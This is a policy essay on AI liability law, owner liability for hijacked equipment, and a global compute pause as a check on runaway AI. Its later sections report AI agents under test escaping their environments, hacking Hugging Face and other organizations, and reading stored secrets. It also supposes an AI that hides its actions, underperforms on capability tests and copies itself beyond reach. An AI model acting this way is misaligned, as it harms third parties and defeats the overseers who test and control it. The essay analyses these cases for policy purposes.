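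In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay after its website chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal applied a negligence standard to the airline as the chatbot's deployer, and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows defendants to dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault, so developers and users can still blame each other. AB 316 also does not settle which human should take on the share of fault that some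 mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment assigned to the AI.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill with chatbots in mind. In her office's statement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The best-known early lawsuit of this kind is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Similarly, information is not a product under the European directive.

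The judge also let claims proceed against Google, which the mother accused of supplying technology for the app. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or how to divide fault.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself sued OpenAI in California for strict product liability and negligence (*Raine v. OpenAI*). In its first formal answer, OpenAI blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, which it said breached its terms. Holding the user liable first looks much worse here, because the user is the person who died. Buterin's argument is about users who harm other people, and it is no reason to excuse a developer whose product harms its own user.

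### Congress leans towards developers

Three federal bills would divide the cost of AI harm in different ways. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026. This report's description of the bill's standards comes from PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the start of October 2026. It would amend the main federal law against hacking (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, which NBC News covered, concerns AI tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers.

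| Bill | When the developer is liable | When the deployer or user is liable |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design, inadequate warnings or a broken express warranty; strictly, if the product is unreasonably dangerous | The deployer substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable precautions | The operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage |
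| Lummis bill | It acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct | The professional stays responsible under existing law |

The hacking bill is stricter on developers than on operators, since a developer can be liable for what it should have known. Hawley's plan had sounded more even-handed when he announced it, because Roll Call described liability for both reckless design and reckless deployment. The bill also carries criminal penalties, which could deter someone who can't pay damages.

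The Lummis bill comes closest to Buterin's ordering, and it applies where the case for that ordering is strongest. A doctor, for example, can judge an AI's advice better than most users can, and usually has malpractice insurance to pay for a mistake.

More proposals aimed at developers followed the summer's attacks. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

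Congress could also remove state rules. In 2025 the House passed a ban on new state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A narrower House draft from June 2026 would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave laws on use or deployment in place, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. This would shift state regulation from developers towards users and deployers. Ordinary negligence suits would probably survive, because negligence law does not specifically regulate AI.

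Senate negotiators' September 2026 draft would override state AI laws but give developers a duty of care, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains. Unlike a lawsuit, this power could be used before anyone gets hurt, but it relies on a central authority of the kind Buterin distrusts. Another Senate draft would override state rules and allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*.

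### Insurers are backing away from the general risk

None of these rules helps a victim if the defendant cannot pay, and ordinary business insurance has become a less reliable way to pay for AI claims. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest of them, when added to a general liability policy, excludes injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for some of its professional and management policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. But since 2025 Armilla has sold specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

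A small deployer may therefore think it is insured when it isn't. This weakens liability for users and deployers more than for large developers, which have other money to pay claims.

The European directive does not require anyone to carry insurance. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Buterin's shorter timeline for superintelligence, five years from January 2025, would end before that deadline.

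### What is left of the user-first order

European law has moved firmly towards holding developers, and companies that sell AI under their own brands, liable for injuries and damage to private property. The main American liability bills would do the same. Users and deployers still bear most of the cost of financial losses and damage to businesses, under contracts such as JPMorgan's and ordinary fault rules. Current law therefore fits Buterin's ordering best for everyday commercial losses, where customers are most likely to be able to pay.

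Under the European rules, a user's wrongdoing does not reduce what a developer owes for a defective product, which gives developers some reason to watch their customers. This is the centralizing pressure Buterin feared, although the exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects some of the independent developers he most wanted to keep. The rules also do little to make users demand safer tools, because someone who buys a dangerous agent and uses it with ordinary care will usually owe nothing to a stranger it harms, even seriously. A d/acc supporter who wanted to restore that incentive in Europe could start with the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue a careless deployer without relieving the developer of liability.

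## Should owners of hacked equipment be liable for what an AI does with it?

Buterin also suggests extending liability beyond an AI's users, deployers and developers to people who have no connection with it. If an AI takes over equipment, for instance by hacking it, and uses it to do something catastrophically harmful, the equipment's owner or operator would be liable. Suppose an AI breaks into a laboratory's computers and uses its machines to make a dangerous virus. The laboratory would owe damages to the people who fell ill, even if it had never used an AI product.

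Buterin calls liability for owners of hacked equipment under-explored. He thinks it suits d/acc well because it gives a very wide range of people a reason to secure the world's infrastructure, especially computers and biological laboratories. It also works when other kinds of liability fail, since a victim can sue the owner of a hacked laboratory even if nobody can trace the AI, or if the AI belongs to a foreign military that ignores lawsuits.

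Buterin presents the rule as a way to reach parties who are more likely to have money. That is true of a cloud company, but usually not of someone whose home router is hacked. Most of the rule's effects depend on whether careful owners would have to pay and how to divide the damages when an AI uses thousands of machines, and he leaves both questions open.

### The earlier debate about hijacked computers

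Lawyers debated a similar question when the main worry was viruses and worms. The National Research Council's *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection and the Law* (2003) has a chapter on liability for unsecured systems. Lichtman and Posner (2004) make a detailed case for third-party liability in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, because people who write malicious code are very hard to trace and can rarely pay for the damage. In such situations the law often makes a third party liable if they can control the wrongdoer or limit the harm. Employers answer for their employees, for example, and landlords can be liable if they take too few precautions against crime.

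Their proposal would give internet service providers, the companies that connect people to the internet, some responsibility when a subscriber sent out a virus or had such lax security that an attacker could take over the subscriber's computer. They chose providers because malicious code has to pass through them. Suing providers is also more practical than suing subscribers, since there are far fewer providers and they have more money. But this liability also gives a few companies a reason to monitor everyone's traffic, which Buterin wants to avoid. His rule leaves responsibility with whoever owns or runs each machine.

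Critics of provider liability worried that providers would drop any customer who looked risky. Hamdani, in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, argued that providers would exclude too many customers because they don't capture the full value of what those customers do online. Lichtman and Posner accept that a new subscriber benefits other people, such as merchants and friends, but they would handle this with a subsidy. They point out that restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, and nobody suspends the health code for that reason. This is a good answer if a government pays the subsidy.

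Another worry was that subscribers would stop protecting themselves once providers had to pay. Lichtman and Posner compare subscribers to pedestrians, who can also prevent accidents by taking care. The law still holds drivers liable, but it adjusts what they owe when the pedestrian was careless too.

American law mostly went the other way. A 1996 law protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post. In *Rebooting Cybertort Law*, Rustad and Koenig (2005) complained that courts had stretched it to block all tort liability. The economist Eli Dourado thought providers could manage without liability. In a paper he summarized on the blog Technology Liberation Front (2012), he documented informal institutions through which providers already set rules against malware and punished violators. So there is little evidence on how liability for hijacked computers would work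 in practice.

### Does a hacker's crime break the chain of causation?

A victim who sues a careless owner has to show that the carelessness caused the harm. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to find this when someone else's deliberate crime came between the two, because they see the criminal as the real cause. The main exception is when the owner's behaviour was careless because it created a risk of that kind of crime.

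American courts have disagreed about how far the exception goes. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a federal appeals court in Washington held a truck's owner liable after an employee left the key in the ignition and a thief ran someone over. California's Supreme Court refused to hold a car owner liable on similar facts in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954). A server without a password is a lot like a car with the key in it, since a password is meant to keep out strangers who will try to get in. Each hijacking also makes the next one easier to foresee.

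An AI complicates this because it can't commit a crime in the legal sense. If a terrorist told it to hack the server, the usual argument about intervening crimes applies. But if the AI acted without instructions, the only human conduct between the owner's carelessness and the harm may be a developer's carelessness, and courts are much more willing to hold two careless parties liable together. Victims might therefore find it easier to sue the owner when the AI acted alone. California's AB 316 would not help them, since the owner of a hijacked machine has not developed, modified or used the AI.

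A legislature could remove the difficulty by declaring that hacking does not break the chain of causation. It would then have to decide which owners the rule covers.

### How much security would owners buy?

Suppose a $300 fix cuts a machine's yearly chance of being taken over from 2% to 0.5%, and an AI that takes over the machines it needs will do $100 million of harm. The owner's incentive to buy the fix depends on how many hacked machines the liability is divided among.

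| | Harm shared among 10,000 machines | Harm through one critical machine |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's share of the harm | $10,000 | $100 million |
| Expected yearly damages without the fix | $200 | $2 million |
| Expected yearly damages with it | $50 | $500,000 |
| Saving | $150 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the fix | $300 | $300 |

When 10,000 machines share the harm, an owner doesn't buy the fix, and would buy it only if fewer than 5,000 shared it. This isn't necessarily a bad result, because fixing all 10,000 machines would cost $3 million and prevent $1.5 million of expected harm. But if the manufacturer could protect them all with a $500,000 software update, the update would be well worth it. For home routers and cameras, it therefore makes more sense to put pressure on the manufacturer than on the owner.

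The owner of the critical machine buys the fix immediately and would pay up to $1.5 million a year for it. So the rule would matter most where a large harm has to pass through very few machines, as it might at a cloud platform, the control room of a power grid or a company that makes DNA to order.

This assumes that the owner can pay, but anyone with more than $20,000 to lose would buy a fix this cheap. Joint and several liability would change the result in the shared case, because victims could collect all their damages from the richest owner. A bank with one hijacked printer might have to pay for the harm done through thousands of other people's routers.

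It also assumes that the AI can't use a different machine. If a hundred laboratories have the equipment it needs, and it needs only one, a laboratory that improves its security may just lead the AI to hack another. The careful laboratory then avoids liability, but the harm still happens. Nearly all of the laboratories would have to improve their security to prevent it.

### Negligence or strict liability?

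In this example, negligence and strict liability lead to the same decisions about the $300 fix. Under negligence, a court that weighs costs against benefits wouldn't blame an owner for refusing to spend $300 to prevent $150 of harm. It would blame the owner of the critical machine for skipping the fix, so that owner buys it and owes nothing afterwards.

The rules differ over the 0.5% risk that remains. Under strict liability, the critical machine's owner would pay an average of $500,000 a year for takeovers that reasonable care could not have stopped. That gives the owner a reason to look for better protection, take the machine offline or get out of the business. This may be good if the business is storing dangerous viruses, but it would be bad for a hospital.

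Strict liability becomes harsher on owners as AI gets better at hacking. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a "zero-day", a flaw nobody had known about, and owners can't repair such flaws in advance. Negligence therefore seems the better rule for most equipment. The case for strict liability is strongest for the few kinds of equipment that could help kill very large numbers of people, which society might want fewer people to own anyway.

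### Security duties that already exist

The European Union already imposes security duties on both makers and operators, through separate laws. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 mainly applies to makers of hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Their products must be sold without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and makers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties start in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

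NIS2, a 2022 directive on network and information security, requires organizations that run important services to manage their security risks and report serious incidents. These organizations include power companies, hospitals, cloud providers, data centres and some research organizations. Fines for the most important ones can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. With some exceptions, NIS2 doesn't cover organizations with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover below €10 million.

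This division matches the worked example fairly well. The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the makers of the 10,000 ordinary machines, and NIS2 regulates the owners of many critical ones. Neither law requires a household to secure its router. A small laboratory with dangerous equipment may also fall outside NIS2, because the directive's coverage depends mostly on size and sector, and size is a poor guide to how much harm an AI could do with the equipment.

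Both laws rely on regulators and fines, so neither gives people harmed by a hijacked machine a general right to compensation from its owner. But a regulator can act before any harm occurs, and can fine a company that would go bankrupt before it could pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Buterin's rule would add most in countries without such laws, and for dangerous equipment that these laws don't cover.

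### Who would have paid for the 2026 hacks?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved several hijacked systems with different owners. OpenAI was testing its models, with their usual safeguards reduced, on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models targeted Hugging Face's database to get secret information that would help them in the test. They ran the attack from a customer's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, on the cloud platform Modal. They also relayed traffic through an account on another service and stored data in an account on a third.

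Modal says its own platform was never compromised. The customer had put a program online that required no authentication and was designed to run code sent by anyone. Buterin's rule is hard to apply here, because it isn't clear that the agent "took over" a machine that its operator had opened to everyone. The sandbox was reportedly connected with CyberGym, an earlier set of hacking tasks from the same Berkeley researchers. One of the researchers told Bloomberg he didn't know who had set up the sandbox.

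The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets. If the law applied Buterin's liability rule to each system's owner, but didn't require a catastrophe first, the results would be roughly as follows.

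| Owner or operator | Under negligence | Under strict liability for owners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, whose test environment and internal systems the agents took over | Probably pays, because it missed warnings | Pays |
| Modal's customer, who left the sandbox open | Might pay, if a court finds a duty to strangers | Pays, if using an open sandbox counts as a takeover |
| Modal, which hosted the sandbox | Probably doesn't pay, because it supplied security controls and open access was not the default | Pays only if the law counts the host as an owner or operator |
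| Hugging Face, whose servers the agents took over | Pays others who were harmed only if its own security was careless | Pays others harmed through its servers |

With Buterin's restriction to catastrophes, none of them would pay under the owner rule, since the damage was far too small.

The evidence of negligence is much stronger against OpenAI than against anyone else. A monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff on call decided not to stop the test. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful, so a claim against OpenAI would probably need evidence of negligence.

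Both of the main lawsuits so far are against OpenAI. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued in September, claiming that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and citing AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general sued in November, describing OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance (Farrell, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled the company out for a problem that other AI companies share.

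Federal hacking law is a less certain basis for liability. According to the Independent Tribune, the statute requires intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program breaks in without a human's direction. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points to a provision based on recklessness, which might cover a company that deliberately turns off safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks.

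An owner rule would have let Hugging Face collect from Modal's customer as well. But it might not have prevented much, because the agents had several other accounts and public web tools and could probably have launched the attack from somewhere else. Only OpenAI could have stopped the whole campaign at its source. Owner liability therefore looks like a poor substitute for developer liability when the developer is rich and known. It would have been more useful if the same attack had come from an open-weight model run by someone anonymous.

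Anthropic and Meta found similar incidents in their own tests. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, mostly with basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator that left the models connected to the internet. Meta also blamed an error by its evaluator, Irregular. Under a negligence rule, a careless evaluator might have to pay damages along with the developer.

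### Objections to charging the owners

Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic told them, which is a problem for any rule that relies on owners to judge their own security. They already had a reason to choose better passwords, since the data at risk was theirs. A remote chance of owing money to strangers probably would not have made them much more careful.

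A list of required precautions would make the rule easier to follow. Lichtman and Posner describe how American copyright law protects online services from some claims if they take specified steps, such as promptly removing infringing material. A similar "safe harbour" could protect owners who require authentication, install updates and restrict a machine's outgoing connections. Insurers could check some of these precautions from outside, but they can't check an AI model's trustworthiness that way. The list would need regular revision to avoid the fault Buterin found in SB 1047.

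Small firms would still find it harder to comply than large ones. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Few gyms could have inspected the software well enough to prevent this. Buterin would limit liability to catastrophes, so the gym would not face a lawsuit over a lost place in a class. But if an AI used a small firm's computer in a catastrophe, the damages would ruin the firm, and making them larger would give it little more reason to be careful.

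Strict liability would also punish some owners who were mainly victims, and it might discourage them from reporting attacks. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). Hugging Face later published a technical timeline that other companies could learn from. A company that owed damages for everything an intruder did with its servers would have good reason to keep an attack secret. Negligence with a safe harbour reduces this problem, because a careful owner would risk much less liability by reporting an attack.

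For d/acc, the most serious objection is that owners would move to a few large cloud providers. Someone who runs a server at home would have to learn security or buy insurance, while a large provider could include both in its service. If providers were also liable, they might monitor their customers and refuse the risky ones. In the worked example, this would move the work of 10,000 separate machines onto one platform. The platform would have a strong incentive to buy the fix and could pay for many harms, but an AI that got past its defences could use all 10,000 customers' computing power at once.

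Limiting the rule to careless owners of equipment that could do catastrophic harm would avoid much of this pressure, because most people who run their own servers would not be covered. It would also give up most of the "very broad incentive" that attracted Buterin to the idea, but that seems a reasonable trade-off given how little the broad version would do for ordinary machines.

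## What would cutting the world's compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two achieve?

Lawsuits cannot stop an AI that is already causing a catastrophe, so Buterin wants to keep the hardware pause in reserve. The pause would stop only industrial hardware, so most of the remaining compute would be in consumer devices and in data-centre chips that it missed.

Over several generations of AI, quality has depended heavily on compute, especially in the early versions of a new approach. He therefore thinks that dividing the available compute by 10 or 100 could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast fight against the people trying to stop it. He also argues that people work harder and better in an emergency, and writes that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Nobody can measure that ratio, but the cut's effect on AI is easier to estimate.

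### How far back would the cut take the world?

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute grows by a factor of g each year. Dividing the stock by c takes it back to where it stood this many years earlier:

years = ln(c) / ln(g)

This is how long the stock of compute takes to grow by a factor of c. If compute doubles every year, a 90% cut (c = 10) takes the world back 3.3 years and a 99% cut (c = 100) takes it back 6.6 years.

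Compute has been growing faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold over the latest year, and the growth in "agentic inference capacity", the amount of work by AI agents that the world's chips can support, at 4.6-fold. The faster the growth, the less time a cut gains:

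| Measure | Growth per year | 90% cut | 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple doubling | 2× | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Capacity added each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| Total capacity, latest year | 2.6× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Total capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Agentic inference capacity, latest year | 4.6× | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

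The formula assumes steady growth, but growth has been uneven. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used as the unit. Another 2.6-fold growth would bring the total to about 50 million by the end of 2026. A 90% cut would then leave 5 million, roughly the total in autumn 2024 according to Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures. A 99% cut would leave 500,000, the total in spring 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The two cuts would therefore take the stock back a little over two years and about three and a half years. The larger cut goes back less far than the formula suggests because the stock grew so quickly in 2023.

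After a 99% cut, the remaining compute would still exceed what OpenAI had at the end of 2024, which Epoch AI estimates was equivalent to about 400,000 H100s. The cut works much better if what remains is scattered among laptops and small server rooms, because slow connections would make it hard to combine.

### What would the cut leave in place?

People would still know how to use chips far better than they did in 2023. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that, with the same algorithms, the horizon grows with training compute to the power of about 0.45. On that estimate, if a model trained with full compute could manage eight-hour tasks, one trained on a tenth of the compute would manage tasks of nearly three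 hours, and one trained on a hundredth would manage one-hour tasks.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so these losses equal roughly 10 and 21 months of progress, much less than one would expect from the hardware figures. The estimate comes from only two families of models, and the relationship flattens somewhat for the largest models, which would make the losses even smaller.

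Algorithms would also keep improving during the pause, though nobody knows how fast. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a year of algorithmic progress normally has the same effect as multiplying compute by 3.5. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in 1.8 years and a 99% cut in 3.7 years. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. If their progress slowed in proportion to their compute, a 90% cut would reduce the yearly gain from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.13.

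The truth is probably in between. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives human researchers about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress and experiments the other third. With those weights, a 90% cut in compute would roughly halve the pace of algorithmic progress, to about 1.8-fold a year. After two years, a new training run on a tenth of the old compute would achieve only about a third of what a run could before the cut. So a 90% cut would probably hold back new models for the full two years, but might not for much longer.

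Models trained before the cut would still exist, but there would be fewer chips to run them on, so a runaway AI would have perhaps a tenth as many copies of itself, or slower ones. Buterin's argument about a fast fight is most convincing here, because people don't need chips to think. But they would lose most of the AI they were using to find and fix security flaws.

Nobody could recall the open-weight models that people had already downloaded, either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best of them four months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI later put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. By the time a closed model did something alarming enough to cause a pause, thousands of people might already have a copy of an open model nearly as capable.

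AI systems that do research complicate the estimate. The more of the researchers' work AI does, the more a cut slows research, because it removes researchers as well as their equipment. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on the same chips, and calls a shortage of compute the best objection to the idea that this could happen. A cut could therefore be very effective before such a loop started, but a later one would not undo what the AI had already discovered.

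### Can a laptop catch up in five years?

Buterin's estimate that laptops trail supercomputers by about five years looks too slow for running models and a little too fast for training them.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Epoch AI also reports that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost falls a hundredfold in about two years.

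Training gets cheaper more slowly. If algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year and chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the historical rate according to Epoch AI, training costs would fall nearly 2,000-fold in five years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $50,000. A small company could afford that, but the training would still take far more computing than a laptop can do.

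Most of the models that people run at home are trained in data centres, so a pause would also slow the supply of new ones and somewhat extend Buterin's five years. But a pause would do nothing about a dangerous model whose parameters were already public, and one much longer than two years would give owners of ordinary computers time to get good at running such a model.

### What would people lose?

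Most of the more than one billion people who use AI have nothing to do with superintelligence, and neither does most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest ran things like social media recommendations, image generators, and models for biology and robotics. A global cut would affect all of these uses, but exempting them would be risky because frontier developers can rent other people's chips. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI.

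Scarce compute goes to whoever can pay for it. Epoch AI expects that even an ordinary shortage would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller, cheaper ones. Those users might not suffer for long, since small models improve quickly. But a sudden 90% cut would be far worse than an ordinary shortage. The world managed with 5 million H100s' worth of compute in 2024, but companies have since come to rely on AI agents for work they no longer have the staff to do.

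Science would slow down too. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models. Medical research relies on many of the same tools, and hospitals could not be exempted because the permission would apply to every chip or to none.

Switching off most of the world's AI chips and data centres could do severe financial damage, because their owners would still have to pay for them. Spending on these chips and data centres is close to $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that five of the largest builders were on track to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in.

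Buterin thinks the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. That seems right if the chance of use is small. An investor who sees a 2% chance each year of a one-year, 90% cut expects to lose about 1.8% of a year's output, which is much less than the normal variation in the business. The risk might matter more to a company with large debts, since a single bad year could bankrupt it.

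### How many lives would a delay cost?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is worried about a much larger harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped could cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares launching one to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In its simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 after a successful launch because they would always have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above about 97%.

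A pause only delays the launch, and on the same assumptions a short delay is fairly easy to justify. Spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly means that 2.5% of people die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, waiting a year gains more life than it loses if the year's work brings that chance below about 18%. The 2.5% figure is too high for a short pause, because the 62 million people who die each year are only about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the work would only have to lower the chance to about 19.4%.

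The argument also covers only people who are already alive. Someone who cares about future generations will accept a longer delay to avoid extinction. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors. The deaths are still a serious objection to pausing for decades, or to a pause that doesn't reduce the risk.

Bostrom favours a short pause in many scenarios, after artificial general intelligence exists but before its developers fully deploy it. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers can study the real system, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and good progress for about another year. After that, he expects further waiting to help less and less. In his models, the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years, a range that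 includes Buterin's one or two years.

But Bostrom's researchers spend the pause running experiments on the finished system, and Buterin would switch off most of the machines they need. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might divide its compute, with about 64% going to making models more capable and only 8% to safeguards and other research. The 8% would just fit if the company kept a tenth of its compute, but not if it kept 1%. The company might also spend the whole remaining tenth on making models more capable. Capabilities research would then lose only 84% of its compute, while the safety researchers would lose all of theirs. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the length of Buterin's pause better than it supports cutting all compute alike, and it fits more easily with plans that limit only capabilities research.

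### What should set it off?

Buterin doesn't say which warning signs would justify a pause. Hardly anyone would have shut down 90% of the world's compute over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example. But a more capable AI might start the same way, and by the time the damage was clearly catastrophic, it could have copied itself to machines the pause didn't reach.

Public harm is a particularly slow signal. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026, before and after the attack, and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Signals inside the companies come earlier, but they help only if people act on them, and OpenAI's staff did not act on the ones they had.

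It may be better to start a pause when AI reaches a certain level of capability than to wait until it causes harm. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a temporary pause on improving frontier models and considers which levels of capability should prompt a slowdown. One candidate would be the share of AI research that AI does autonomously. This could still leave very little time, because if the use of research agents kept doubling every month, it would grow 64-fold during six months of negotiations. Chips that need a new signature every week would stop within days of a decision to pause, so nearly all of the delay would come from noticing the danger and agreeing that it was real.

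The hardest case is an AI that hides what it is doing. It might give no warning sign until it no longer needed the chips that people could switch off. A trigger based on capability tests could still work, unless the AI also underperformed on them.

Acting early means more false alarms, and if one delayed AI by a year, people would probably ignore any later alarm. Buterin's weekly signatures could avoid this because the first stop could last only a week or two. A one-week stop would cause about a fiftieth of the delay of a one-year stop, and it would give investigators time to look. Bostrom finds that when tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, it is better to base the length of the wait on their results than to choose a date in advance. The tests he models are crude, and are better at spotting a very dangerous system than at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they would be good enough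 for deciding whether to extend an emergency stop.

### What would people do with the time?

Some of the defences d/acc calls for could be put in place quickly in an emergency. Companies can replace weak passwords and take exposed machines offline within days, and governments can stockpile masks. Refitting the ventilation in millions of buildings would take much longer than two years.

The pause would also take away one of the defenders' best tools. Buterin is hopeful about defence partly because AI helps people build other technologies and because software has become much easier to write. Defenders who lost 90% of their AI compute would need a great wartime effort to make up for it. It would be better to write the software before the pause, which is a reason to spend on defence now whether or not anybody builds the switch.

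Other problems need political decisions more than engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Governments are unlikely to resolve these problems in a year, but they might agree on who may train the next generation of models and what tests those models must pass. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to spend the year setting up something more durable.

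### What happens when the chips come back?

If nothing else changes during the pause, switching the chips back on returns the world to the danger it was in before. The danger could easily be greater, because factories might go on making chips in the meantime. If the world's stock of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, available compute would jump 25-fold at the end of a one-year pause at 10% of the pre-pause level, and 625-fold at the end of a two-year pause at 1%. A 625-fold increase would take about seven years under normal growth.

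If algorithms also kept improving 3.5-fold a year during the pause, developers would come out of it with the same hardware and ideas they would have had without it. They would need a few months to train new models and catch up, and they would have skipped the intermediate models that people might have learned from. This is the worst case, since a shortage of compute would slow research and few companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use. But investors who were sure the pause would end on a fixed date might well stockpile chips.

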